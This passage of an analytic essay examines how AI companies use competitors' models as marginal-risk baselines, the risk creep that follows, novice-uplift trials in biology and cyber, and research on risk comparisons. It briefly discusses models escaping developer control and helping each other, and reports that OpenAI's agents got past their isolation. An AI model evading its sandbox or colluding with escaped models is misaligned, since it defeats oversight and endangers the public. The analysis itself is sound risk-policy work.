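*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, helped bring marginal risk into AI policy debates. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what already exists, which makes sense to ask about when people can already find dangerous information elsewhere. Using a competitor's model as the baseline came later. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a published safety framework referred to this comparison, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

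The baselines varied in strength. Amazon wrote about help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might or might not include competitors' models. Microsoft specifically mentioned models with downloadable weights. Meta's February 2025 framework placed a model at its critical level only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, that test would exclude almost every model from the critical level once two companies had equally dangerous models, since the catastrophe could occur without either. Williams and colleagues thought it unclear how Meta applied the definition.

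Several companies have rewritten their frameworks since then. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among those that published or updated fuller versions, but criticizes some of these for lacking quantitative thresholds. The comparison with competitors is more explicit in Anthropic's and Google's newer frameworks.

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic adopted a broader exception for competition in October 2024. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened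 with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures would keep the risk "below acceptable levels". The July 2026 version separates the safeguards Anthropic plans whatever others do from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it no longer commits to adopting alone.

Google has changed how it takes other developers into account. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that adopting its own protocols might depend on whether others did the same, but it removed that line in September. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) now lists other public models among the factors the company considers when deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. Google says the marginal risk of releasing its own model "is likely low" if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

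Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, stay more protective than the competitor and share information to support its claim. In May 2026, OpenAI described the framework as still the foundation of its approach, but by August it was revising the document.

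### When a competitor's model makes yours less risky

The companies' reasoning has some force. Suppose a criminal can already download a model that will help him break into a clinic. If OpenAI's safeguards stop him from using its equally capable model, he will use the downloaded one, and the clinic will be no safer. The safeguards also cost money and block some legitimate users. Williams and colleagues accept that scaling them back in such a case seems reasonable at first sight.

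Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused to make its models safer while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to plan for.

To use a competitor's model as an excuse for weaker safeguards, a company has to establish three things:

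1. The competitor's model really is as dangerous.
2. Its safeguards really are weaker.
3. Weakening one's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

Companies struggle to judge what even their own models can do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections, it was still working out whether the model needed them. It would know much less about a competitor's model, and might have to rely on a system card or a press release that exaggerates what the model can do. Safeguards are also hard to judge because some are secret, and others, such as changes made during training, may not be visible to someone testing the finished model. A company under commercial pressure may also overrate its own safeguards and underrate those of its competitors.

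The third depends on the type of harm. For misuse, Williams and colleagues say that criminals would have to know that the riskier model exists and be able to switch to it easily. Neither is certain, because a criminal might stick with a famous model he already uses, or lack the hardware to run a downloadable one. The two models would also have to be no more useful together than apart. Williams and colleagues think this unlikely, since different models have different strengths and an attacker can use both.

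The argument that a competitor's system already poses the same risk mostly fails for accidents. People who get bad medical advice from a chatbot weren't looking for bad advice and wouldn't have sought it elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that weak safeguards lead to one seriously harmful answer in every 100,000 conversations. A competitor with weak safeguards and 10 million conversations a year gives 100 such answers. If a company with 40 million conversations a year previously gave none and lowers its safeguards to the same level, it adds 400, and it can't subtract the competitor's 100 from that total.

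The risks also add up when models might escape their developers' control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, almost double. If escaped models helped each other, the total risk would be higher still. A competitor's carelessness is therefore a better excuse for relaxing a filter on information that criminals can easily get elsewhere than for relaxing the controls on a model that acts by itself.

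### How small steps add up

Even when each comparison is accurate, a series of small increases can add up. In the invented example, the four models added 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 points. A company with a rule that no model may add more than 3 points to its predecessor could have released all of them without coming close to its limit. The steps add up to the whole difference from the world before AI:

1 + 1.5 + 2 + 2.5 = 9 − 2 = 7 points

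Limiting the risk that each release adds does not limit the total risk. Ten models that each added 2.9 points would bring the success rate to 31%, and at every release the company could correctly report that it had obeyed its rule. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Alaga and Chen, Williams and colleagues, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also warn of it, the last two using the story of a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up.

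Total risk can rise faster when there are several companies, because each can treat the others' latest releases as the baseline. A single careless developer may then lower the standard for all of them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the further possibility that companies will include in the baseline models they expect competitors to release. Each might then act recklessly partly because it predicted that the others would.

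The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* rejects marginal risk as an excuse for building dangerous systems. Its example is a virus laboratory with security so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. That is about 11% a year, and it doesn't get smaller if the laboratory next door is equally careless. One objection in the comments was that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. The reply gave the example of three developers with independent chances of 80% each. If those are chances of causing a catastrophe, the first two bring the total to 96%. The third raises it to 99.2%, so its marginal risk is 3.2 percentage points, or about 1/31 of the total.

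By that calculation, each of the three could call its contribution small, since each is the "third" when it takes the other two as given. Courts have faced this problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos in five mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to make him ill. Each mine's operator could say that he would have become ill without exposure there. Some legal systems nevertheless hold every operator liable, because otherwise none would be.

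Marginal risk is sometimes a useful measure, since blocking a recipe that is in every library would achieve little. If the post means that it is never useful, it overstates its case. Even in virus research, people occasionally argue that one more laboratory working on a familiar virus adds little risk, though Williams and colleagues point out that such laboratories are strictly regulated. Marginal risk becomes misleading when a small increase is presented as the total risk.

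Anthropic's current policy partly addresses this. The company promises to be candid about absolute risk and to analyse, for each threat, the risk that remains after safeguards. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on a marginal-risk argument to go ahead, it must also publish what it knows about competitors, how this affected its assessment, the benefits of continuing and what it did to alert the public and governments. If the argument plays a major role, its board and oversight trust, as well as its executives, must approve the report. Anthropic might still make a bad decision under these rules, but the public would at least learn that it considered the industry-wide risk high. It is reasonable to demand this of any company, including one with a good argument against stopping unilaterally.

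### Novices in a laboratory

Most statements about marginal risk rest on judgement, but Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much language models, the systems behind chatbots, help novices with laboratory biology. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, they recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

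The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together model part of the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The measured effect of the models was therefore −1.4 percentage points.

With so few successes, that figure is very uncertain. If one more person with a language model had succeeded, the two rates would have been almost equal. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

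Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days earlier. They also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled evidence from all the tasks and estimated that models made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

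The researchers used firewalls to keep the internet group away from chatbots and AI answers in search results. Four people in that group still admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions. The trial therefore measured what models added to a baseline of internet access without AI. It did not test whether a new model added anything beyond what an older one offered.

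A company could fairly write this in a press release: "In a trial of 153 novices in 2025, access to AI models did not significantly increase completion of a complex laboratory workflow, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling." It could not fairly say that AI gives no help with biological weapons. The participants had materials and equipment that a real attacker would have to obtain, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project. Nor could the company say that the result holds for its newest model, which may be much better than those of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as an estimate of the worst case. The company also couldn't credit its safety filters for the result, because the models in the trial ran without safety classifiers.

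The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, so the companies whose models were being tested had an interest in the outcome. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered the trial in advance and assessed the results without knowing who had used a model.

The same baseline can give a far less reassuring result on a different test. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems on a computer. Those with only the internet got about 5% right, and those with language models got over 17%. On one coding task, average scores rose from 0.167 to 0.778, but on a test of long written answers about viruses, the models made no clear difference. The paper gives the overall gain as 4.16 times, with a confidence interval for an odds ratio, whereas the rise from 5% to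 17% is about 3.4 times.

A company that wanted to play down the danger could cite laboratory results, while one that wanted to impress investors could cite results from computer tasks, even though both sets of results use an internet-only baseline. Readers therefore need to know the task as well as the baseline. For biological weapons, the laboratory results are more relevant, because making a weapon takes more than knowing the right answers.

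### Thirty-two steps and twenty hours

Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts. The human baseline for this attack is looser, an estimate by the institute that a person would need about 20 hours.

Earlier models never completed the attack in this test, while the new model did so in three of ten attempts (30%). With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The institute's figure for a human describes how long the job takes. It doesn't come from a trial in which people and models attacked the same network, so it doesn't show how often a person would succeed or how much sooner the model would finish.

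A press release could accurately say that, in three of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated attack on a network without active defenders, and that the attack would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Saying that the model "does 20 hours of a hacker's work" would overstate the result, because it failed the other seven attempts. Stating the marginal risk for real companies would also require estimates of how many attackers lack the skill or time to do the job themselves, how many would use the model, and how often they would get past active defenders.

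The missing information depends on the attacker. A skilled gang could already carry out the attack, so the model mainly saves the gang labour and lets it attack more targets. For an amateur, the model might make an attack possible for the first time. A single figure of 20 hours covers both. A reader who owns a small clinic might care much more about the amateur, since skilled gangs may have been too busy with larger targets to attack her clinic.

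A trial like the one in biology could fill part of the gap. Researchers could ask amateurs to attack a simulated network with the newest model, the previous model or no AI, and compare the three groups. The results would give a pre-AI and a post-AI figure from the same test.

### Which baseline do the benefits get?

Developers can also choose among many baselines for benefits, and they often don't name one. Anthropic's example of the faster Ebola report has a clear baseline, the agency's earlier way of working. Its count of security flaws found with Claude has no baseline, so it includes flaws that people or other tools would have found anyway.

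Anthropic's and Google's rules for weighing benefits against risks also lack a baseline for the benefits. Anthropic's current policy requires it to explain in its risk reports whether, and if so why, it believes the benefits justify the risks. The policy has detailed rules for comparing the company's risks with competitors', but its description of this decision does not specify what to compare the benefits with. Google may accept a lower level of security for a model if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks, but that rule gives no baseline for the benefits either.

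Without a rule for choosing baselines, a company can pick the most flattering one separately for risks and benefits. Suppose the four models in the invented example also help a health agency write a report. The report takes eight hours without AI, four hours with the first model, two with the second, an hour and a quarter with the third, and one hour with the fourth.

| | Benefit of the fourth model | Added risk |
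|---|---|---|
| Compared with no AI | 7 hours saved | 7 points |
| Compared with the third model | 15 minutes saved | 2.5 points |

A company could announce that its new model saves seven hours and adds only 2.5 points of risk. Both numbers are correct, but they come from different rows of the table. An opponent could make the opposite choice and complain that the public must accept 7 points of risk to save a quarter of an hour. To compare like with like, a reader has to take both numbers from the same row, as NTIA did in its study of open weights.

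The rows can also support different decisions. In this example, someone might think that having AI at all was worth the risk, since it saves most of a working day, but that releasing the fourth model was not. Benefits won't always shrink with each new model as they do here, and one might be the first to solve an important problem. But a company that justifies each release by the benefits of AI in general has not shown that the release itself is worthwhile.

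A company that calls its model's added risk small because competitors offer similar models also weakens its case for the model's benefits. If criminals could get the same help from a competitor's model, doctors and programmers usually could too, so the release would also add little benefit. The company might answer that its model is cheaper, or better for some honest purpose, but it would then have to explain why criminals would not prefer it for the same reasons.

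Anthropic could also point to its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy, which is among the benefits it must discuss when it relies on marginal risk. The baseline for that benefit is a future in which Anthropic has fallen behind, which nobody can observe or test. The argument may still be right, but the public would be accepting a measurable risk for a benefit that depends largely on how much better Anthropic would behave than the company that took its place.

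## Does it help to explain a new risk by comparing it with a familiar one?

Even when a company names its baseline, a figure such as "2.5 percentage points" means little to someone who has never had to judge that kind of risk. *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, a chapter from a 1988 manual for the chemical industry, points out that most people know how long three feet is, but few have any feeling for a lifetime risk of 0.047, or about one in 21. People who explain risks therefore often compare the new one with something their audience knows, such as driving or smoking. In debates about AI, they have used electricity, pandemics and nuclear weapons.

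### What people accept, and what they say they accept

In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out from people's behaviour how much risk they would accept. He assumed that society had already reached an acceptable balance between each technology's risks and benefits. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones. By this ratio, if skiers accept a one-in-a-million chance of death per hour, people living near a power station would accept only a one-in-a-billion chance per hour.

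Starr's assumption is weak because a family may live beside a factory without accepting the risk. They may not be able to afford to move, or nobody may have told them what comes out of the chimney.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked people to judge the risks or benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016) and describe its method. The original participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Some rated only the benefits to society and others only the risk of death. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a risk score of 200 meant an item was 20 times as risky as the lowest one.

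Everyone then decided whether each risk was acceptable. People wanted the activity to be safer in half of these judgements, and they found the present level about right in only 40%. If they meant what they said, Starr was wrong to treat existing risks as accepted.

Finally, the participants rated every item on nine seven-point scales:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
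- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well scientists understand it
- how far skill or care can prevent harm
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
- how likely an accident is to be fatal

### How ratings become a map

The researchers averaged the ratings, which gave each activity nine numbers. Many of the scales overlap. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, for example, the newer a risk seemed, the less participants thought the people exposed knew about it (the correlation was 0.86 in absolute value). In 1978 the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces overlapping scales with a few composite ones, and got two composites, which they called dread risk and unknown risk. An activity's scores on the two are its coordinates, so all 30 activities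 can go on a flat map.

A rough version needs only averages. For dread, take the scales for lack of control, large numbers of deaths, gut-level dread and fatal consequences. Nuclear power scored 5.81, 5.97, 5.28 and 5.71 on these in the newer study, once the control scale is turned round so that 7 means uncontrollable. The average is 5.7. For unfamiliarity, average the scales for delay, newness and the two kinds of ignorance. (A real factor analysis gives the scales unequal weights.) Calculated this way from Fox-Glassman and Weber's ratings, six of the activities come out as follows:

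| Activity | Dread, 1 to 7 | Unfamiliarity, 1 to 7 | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 5.7 | 3.7 | 64 |
| Commercial aviation | 5.3 | 2.4 | 34 |
| Motor vehicles | 3.7 | 2.2 | 50 |
| Electric power | 3.5 | 2.9 | 33 |
| Food colouring | 2.8 | 4.5 | 17 |
| Bicycles | 2.5 | 2.3 | 20 |

Food colouring is less familiar than nuclear power by this measure, yet people rated it far less risky. Dread does not fully explain the ratings either. Participants dreaded flying more than driving but rated driving as riskier, presumably because they knew how many people die on the roads.

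In 1987, Slovic summarised the research in *Science*. By then, "dread" also included an unfair split between those who gain and those who bear the risk, and "unknown risk" included effects that people cannot observe. The more people dread a technology, the riskier they consider it and the more they want its risks reduced.

The map still describes average opinion well. Fox-Glassman and Weber's 75 participants, recruited online in 2013, ranked the 30 risks in much the same order as the Oregon group (rank correlation 0.83). Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, asked 382 people about 24 activities, including newer concerns such as global warming and fake news. They found the same two dimensions in the averages but only modest support for them in individual people's ratings. A speaker who knows where the public places a technology on average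 therefore can't assume that a particular listener places it there too.

The second dimension, unknown risk, may also matter less than the early studies suggested. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk. The first two composite scales accounted for almost 80% of the variation, and most of that came from the first, which resembled dread. The second added only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth, and did not fully match the earlier idea of unknown risk.

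### Where would AI go on the map?

Hussain and colleagues included artificial intelligence among the 1,004 items they asked about, but they used the ratings to test the method across all the items rather than to study AI. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers AI in more depth. It measures what people expect, how risky and beneficial they think AI is, and how much they value it. It does not measure dread or unfamiliarity, so the results do not show whether AI belongs near nuclear power or near food colouring.

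A single point labelled "AI" would be hard to interpret. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications and found that attitudes depend heavily on what the AI is used for. People tend to support AI that helps a doctor make a diagnosis and to be more sceptical of AI that replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties. The surveys and experiments barely covered artificial general intelligence, the kind of system that frontier developers hope to build. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) found little systematic research on how people form their views of AI risk.

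The nine scales still allow an informed guess about how people would rate AI risks. An AI-assisted epidemic or a model that escapes its developer would probably score high on both dimensions, because it would be new, hard for a bystander to control and able to harm many people at once. But someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every evening uses it by choice and finds it familiar. She might place the chatbot near home appliances and either catastrophe near nuclear power, so a comparison that suits one could seriously mislead her about the other.

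### A ranking for plant managers

In the late 1980s, new American laws obliged chemical plants to tell their neighbours more about what they released. The industry's trade association commissioned a manual to help managers do it, Covello, Slovic and Sandman (1988), in *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, who drew on the research about dread and control. Their chapter on comparisons sorted them into five ranks, from the kind that put least strain on the public's trust to the kind that put most:

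| Rank | Types of comparison | An example from the manual, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at two times; a standard; different estimates of one risk | The risk is 40% lower than before we installed the scrubbers |
| 2 | Doing something or not doing it; alternative solutions; the same risk elsewhere | Burning our waste carries this risk, a landfill that one |
| 3 | Average and peak risk; one source of a harm and all its sources | Lung cancer cases in the community would rise from 500 to 500.15 |
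| 4 | Risk and cost; risk and benefit; other causes of the same disease | It causes far less lung cancer than natural radon |
| 5 | Unrelated risks | It is less risky than your drive to this meeting |

The drive to the meeting illustrates the problem the manual warned about. Drivers choose to drive, are used to the danger and have some control over it, whereas the plant's neighbours did not choose its emissions and cannot stop them. According to *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, the comparison also appears to imply that the emissions must be more acceptable than driving because they are less dangerous, and that anyone who drives has given up the right to object. This argument is false even if the numbers are correct.

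Comparing the emissions with the natural poison in peanut butter may be even worse than comparing them with driving. People at least know that driving is dangerous, but parents who hear that their children's sandwiches are riskier than the factory are likely to feel patronised and not believe it.

The manual allowed managers to make comparisons with unrelated risks, but only with extreme caution. It also advised a company that believes a risk is large to say so, choose comparisons that show how serious it is, and concentrate on what the company is doing about it.

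Covello and colleagues based the ranking on experience, not an experiment. Sandman later conceded that research had not supported all of the chapter's "seat-of-the-pants conclusions", though he stood by its advice about the worst comparisons.

### Tests of the ranking

Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) tested the ranking in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* They asked four diverse groups of people how acceptable they found 14 statements from the manual, each an example of one of its types. The groups' judgements did not correlate with the manual's ranking. People even rated the comparison of unrelated risks as fairly acceptable.

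Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990), two of whom had helped write the manual, replied in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* They accepted that the criticism of unrelated comparisons might have been misplaced, but gave reasons for caution. The test used a single scenario, in which people advised a plant manager who was about to speak to a concerned but not hostile community. An angry or distrustful community might react differently. The statement about unrelated risks was also unusually modest, since its stated purpose was only to give some perspective on the size of the risk, not to argue that people should accept it because they accepted others.

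Johnson (2003) tested the objection about anger in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?* More than 200 New Jersey residents rated the same statements, using both the original scenario and a new one with open conflict and an unfamiliar manager. The ratings did not match the manual's ranking in either scenario. Ratings from respondents who lived near industry or said the scenario made them angry did not match it either. More than half of all ratings were positive, and respondents' preferences differed too much for any single ranking to suit them all.

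This is fairly strong evidence that the ranking doesn't predict which comparisons people like. However, both studies used the manual's own wording, so the ratings could have differed from the ranking because a good type of comparison had a badly written example. The studies also measured whether people found a statement acceptable, not whether it helped them understand the risk, and people can accept a comparison that misleads them.

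### An asbestos trial with mock jurors

Slovic and colleagues also ran an experiment on how comparisons affect people's judgements. They asked 117 people to act as jurors in the trial of a company that had supplied asbestos insulation to a school. They told every juror that three years at the school added 0.23 deaths per million pupils over a lifetime, or about one in 4.3 million. The jurors then rated the risk from 1 to 7 and decided whether the company was guilty of exposing people to unreasonable risk.

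| Information | Jurors | Average perceived risk | Guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The asbestos figure alone | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| The figure, a table of other risks and a defence expert | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| The same, plus a critic's testimony | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The table of other risks gave 88,000 deaths per million from smoking a pack a day for 20 years and 11 from eating peanut butter daily. The peanut butter figure is about 48 times the asbestos figure. The table clearly reassured people, but the defence expert also told the jurors that he would let his own family attend the school, so the second group heard a comparison and an opinion about acceptability together. The first group helps to separate the two, because its 30 members saw the table after they had answered. It changed their view of the size of the risk much more than their view of the company. Of the 30, 21 lowered their risk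 rating and none raised it, but only two changed their verdict from guilty to not guilty.

The critic then undid the effect without disputing that the risk was probably low. She pointed out that the asbestos level was an average, that levels could be much higher during repair work, and that accepting one risk does not oblige anyone to accept a smaller one. Most of the other risks were voluntary, and even a small risk may be unacceptable if it has no compensating benefit or there is a safer alternative.

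*Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict* (Johnson, 2002) repeated the trial and found both effects again, though much weaker. Jurors' backgrounds and general beliefs about risk, such as how likely cancer is after contact with a carcinogen, mattered more than either the table or the critic. In another version, the defence expert dismissed the likely criticisms in advance, and jurors were then less inclined to change their minds when they encountered those criticisms. Speakers could use this method to explain a comparison's limits honestly or to protect a bad comparison from fair criticism.

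*Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims* (Johnson, 2004) reports a further study of the chemical plant, with 303 New Jersey residents. Some of the comparisons came with the sentence "So our factory's risks should be acceptable to you." People did not rate these comparisons any worse than the others. But the comparisons did not significantly lower people's estimates of the risk, with or without the sentence. The manual therefore probably overstates how much unsuitable comparisons annoy people, and comparisons probably work less well than those who use them to calm the public believe.

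### Comparisons that people make about AI

All of these experiments concerned chemicals or asbestos, so the results may differ for frontier models. The manual's types are still useful for describing AI comparisons, though its ranks do not predict which comparisons people will like.

| What people compare AI with | Nearest type in the manual | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier model | The same risk at two times | 1 |
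| A capability threshold | A standard | 1 |
| Internet search | Doing something or not doing it | 2 |
| Human drivers | Alternative solutions to one problem | 2 |
| Electricity | Risk and benefit, though it fits poorly | 4 |
| Nuclear weapons or pandemics | Unrelated risks | 5 |

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol shows a real improvement. Astra failed to refuse forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks only about a fifth as often as Sol. But Astra is also more capable of carrying out cyberattacks. If each failure with Astra does more than five times as much damage, the risk from such requests has gone up. A reader who sees only the refusal rates may think that the newer model must be safer.

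Comparing a risk with a threshold has a different problem when the company sets the threshold itself. A plant manager compares emissions with a limit set by the government, but OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold that it applied to Astra. People can learn from the comparison which side of the threshold the model is on and that stronger safeguards should follow, but not whether the threshold is in the right place or how far past it the model has gone. The manual's example of emissions at 10% of the permitted level also gives the distance from the limit.

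Comparing a model with internet search shows people how much the model adds to the help they can already get. In the laboratory trial with novices, it added too little for the researchers to detect. But people who hear that a chatbot is "no worse than a search engine" may also conclude that its risk is acceptable, even though most of them never agreed that instructions for making a virus should be easy to find online.

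People have chosen more dramatic comparisons for the gravest dangers. In May 2023, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. The comparison shows how bad the signatories think the outcome could be and how much attention they want governments to give it. The statement doesn't estimate its likelihood, so readers cannot tell whether the signatories mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand.

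The nuclear comparison also evokes strong feelings. Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* reports on a study in which people were more supportive of nuclear power when they saw only its calculated risks and not its name. That study was about power stations, but weapons probably provoke at least as much dread. The comparison usefully suggests that countries might agree on inspections and limits, but it hides the fact that a bomb needs rare materials that inspectors can track, whereas anyone with the right computers can run a copied model. AI also has everyday uses that nuclear weapons lack, such as helping a clinic summarise its records.

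A pandemic resembles AI in that both a virus and a set of model weights can spread by copying. *Factors influencing risk perception during Public Health Emergencies of International Concern (PHEIC)* argues that such emergencies are likely to rank high on both dread and the unknown, partly because the infection is invisible and at first has no cure. But a natural pandemic has no manufacturer who could have tested it, delayed it or decided against it. People who think of AI as an epidemic may therefore rely too much on preparing for the damage and give too little attention to the companies' choices.

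Optimists prefer to compare AI with electricity. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has led AI teams at Google and Baidu, calls AI "the new electricity". This conveys that a single technology can change almost every industry, which a comparison with any one product could not do. Electric power also has an excellent reputation. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants gave it a benefit rating of 86, the highest of all 30 items, and a risk rating of only 33. But engineers had by then spent more than a century learning to control its dangers with fuses, insulation and wiring rules. Somebody who accepts the comparison may give AI credit for safety work that its developers have yet to do. Unlike electric current, AI agents can also look for ways around their safeguards, as OpenAI's agents did when they got past their isolation.

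### Crashes per mile

A self-driving car does the same job as a human driver, and both leave a record that people can count:

crash rate = number of crashes ÷ miles driven

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, publishes its crashes per million miles next to an estimate for human drivers in the same places. Passengers can see roughly how much safer or more dangerous the taxi is than an ordinary car, which is more than they could learn from any of the comparisons with electricity or nuclear weapons.

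Even comparing driverless taxis with human drivers can mislead if they drive on different roads or their crashes are recorded differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have three crashes per million miles in cities and one on motorways, and drive half their miles on each. Their average is two. A driverless taxi that works only in cities and also has two crashes per million miles seems no better than a person, but on the same streets it crashes a third less often. Drivers also often don't tell the police about a scraped bumper, while a car full of sensors can record every knock, so the human rate for minor crashes tends to look too low.

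Deaths are easier to define, but they are rare. In the United States, roughly 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles of driving. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it was safer than people, the fleet would therefore have to drive 250 million miles without killing anyone:

3 ÷ 250,000,000 = 1.2 ÷ 100,000,000

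A low crash rate also leaves out some things that matter to the public. The taxi puts pedestrians at risk as well as the passengers who chose to ride in it. A single software fault can affect every car in the fleet on the same day, whereas one driver's bad habit affects one car. The total number of crashes can also rise even when the rate falls. If cheap taxis tripled the miles people travelled and had two-thirds as many crashes per mile, there would be twice as many crashes.

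A general-purpose model has no standard unit of use comparable to a mile of travel. Conversations vary too much to serve as one, since a conversation may be a request for a poem or an hour of work on a hospital's network. Suppose an older model causes 100 serious harms in 100 million conversations, or one per million. A newer model does the same work in a tenth as many conversations and causes the same 100 harms. Its rate is ten harms per million conversations, although people are no worse off. Counting users or hours would cause similar distortions.

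Harms are also hard to count. The police come to a serious crash, but they may never find out that a fraudster wrote his letters with a chatbot. It's also unclear which human to compare the model with, since it does a translator's work in one conversation and a security expert's in the next. Developers do report rates from their tests, such as Astra's refusal rate, but the testers choose the requests, whereas driverless taxis are measured on trips their passengers choose.

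For a narrow use of a model, a developer or customer could calculate a meaningful error rate. A hospital, for example, could count the dangerous errors per 10,000 prescriptions that pharmacists check with the model and without it. For prescriptions, that rate would be as informative as a crash rate. But adding it to the rates for translations and software repairs would not give the risk of releasing the model.

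### Comparing sizes without asking for consent

"Astra fails to refuse 8.5% of forbidden cyberattack requests, compared with 41% for the previous model" is a comparison of size. It isn't enough to show that people who already live with the previous model should be comfortable with Astra. The critic in the asbestos trial named most of what else matters: who benefits, whether a safer alternative exists, and whether the people at risk have a choice. Her point about averages also applies, because an attacker will use whichever trick works best on Astra, not an average one.

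A company cannot assume that people will accept a risk because they think it is small. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants gave handguns the highest risk rating, 77, but on average were nearly satisfied with the present level of risk. They rated food colouring at only 17 and wanted it to be about three times safer. Across all 30 items, perceived risk was not significantly correlated with how much safer people wanted an activity to be. In 1978, however, the two were correlated, at 0.66 and 0.75, so they are not always unrelated.

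*Is This a Good Risk Comparison?* (Sandman, 1993) gives speakers a checklist that includes whether they are trying to pre-empt the decision about whether a risk is acceptable. Companies that play down a danger are usually the ones suspected of this, but people who warn of a danger can do it too. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons may make listeners feel that strict controls are justified before they hear how likely a disaster is or what the controls would cost. Comparing AI with electricity has the same effect in the other direction, since hardly anyone would choose to give up electricity.

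Leaving out the request to accept the risk will not always prevent suspicion. In Johnson's 2004 study, people who did not see the sentence about acceptable risks were just as likely as those who did to think that the manager was trying to persuade them. The better reason for a developer to leave out such a sentence is that the comparison does not support its claim.

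## How do wording, numbers and stated uncertainty change what people understand?

The same comparison can sound alarming or trivial depending on how someone states it. A woman who switches from one contraceptive pill to another may truthfully be told either that her risk of a blood clot has doubled or that it has risen from 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000.

### A doubled risk of blood clots

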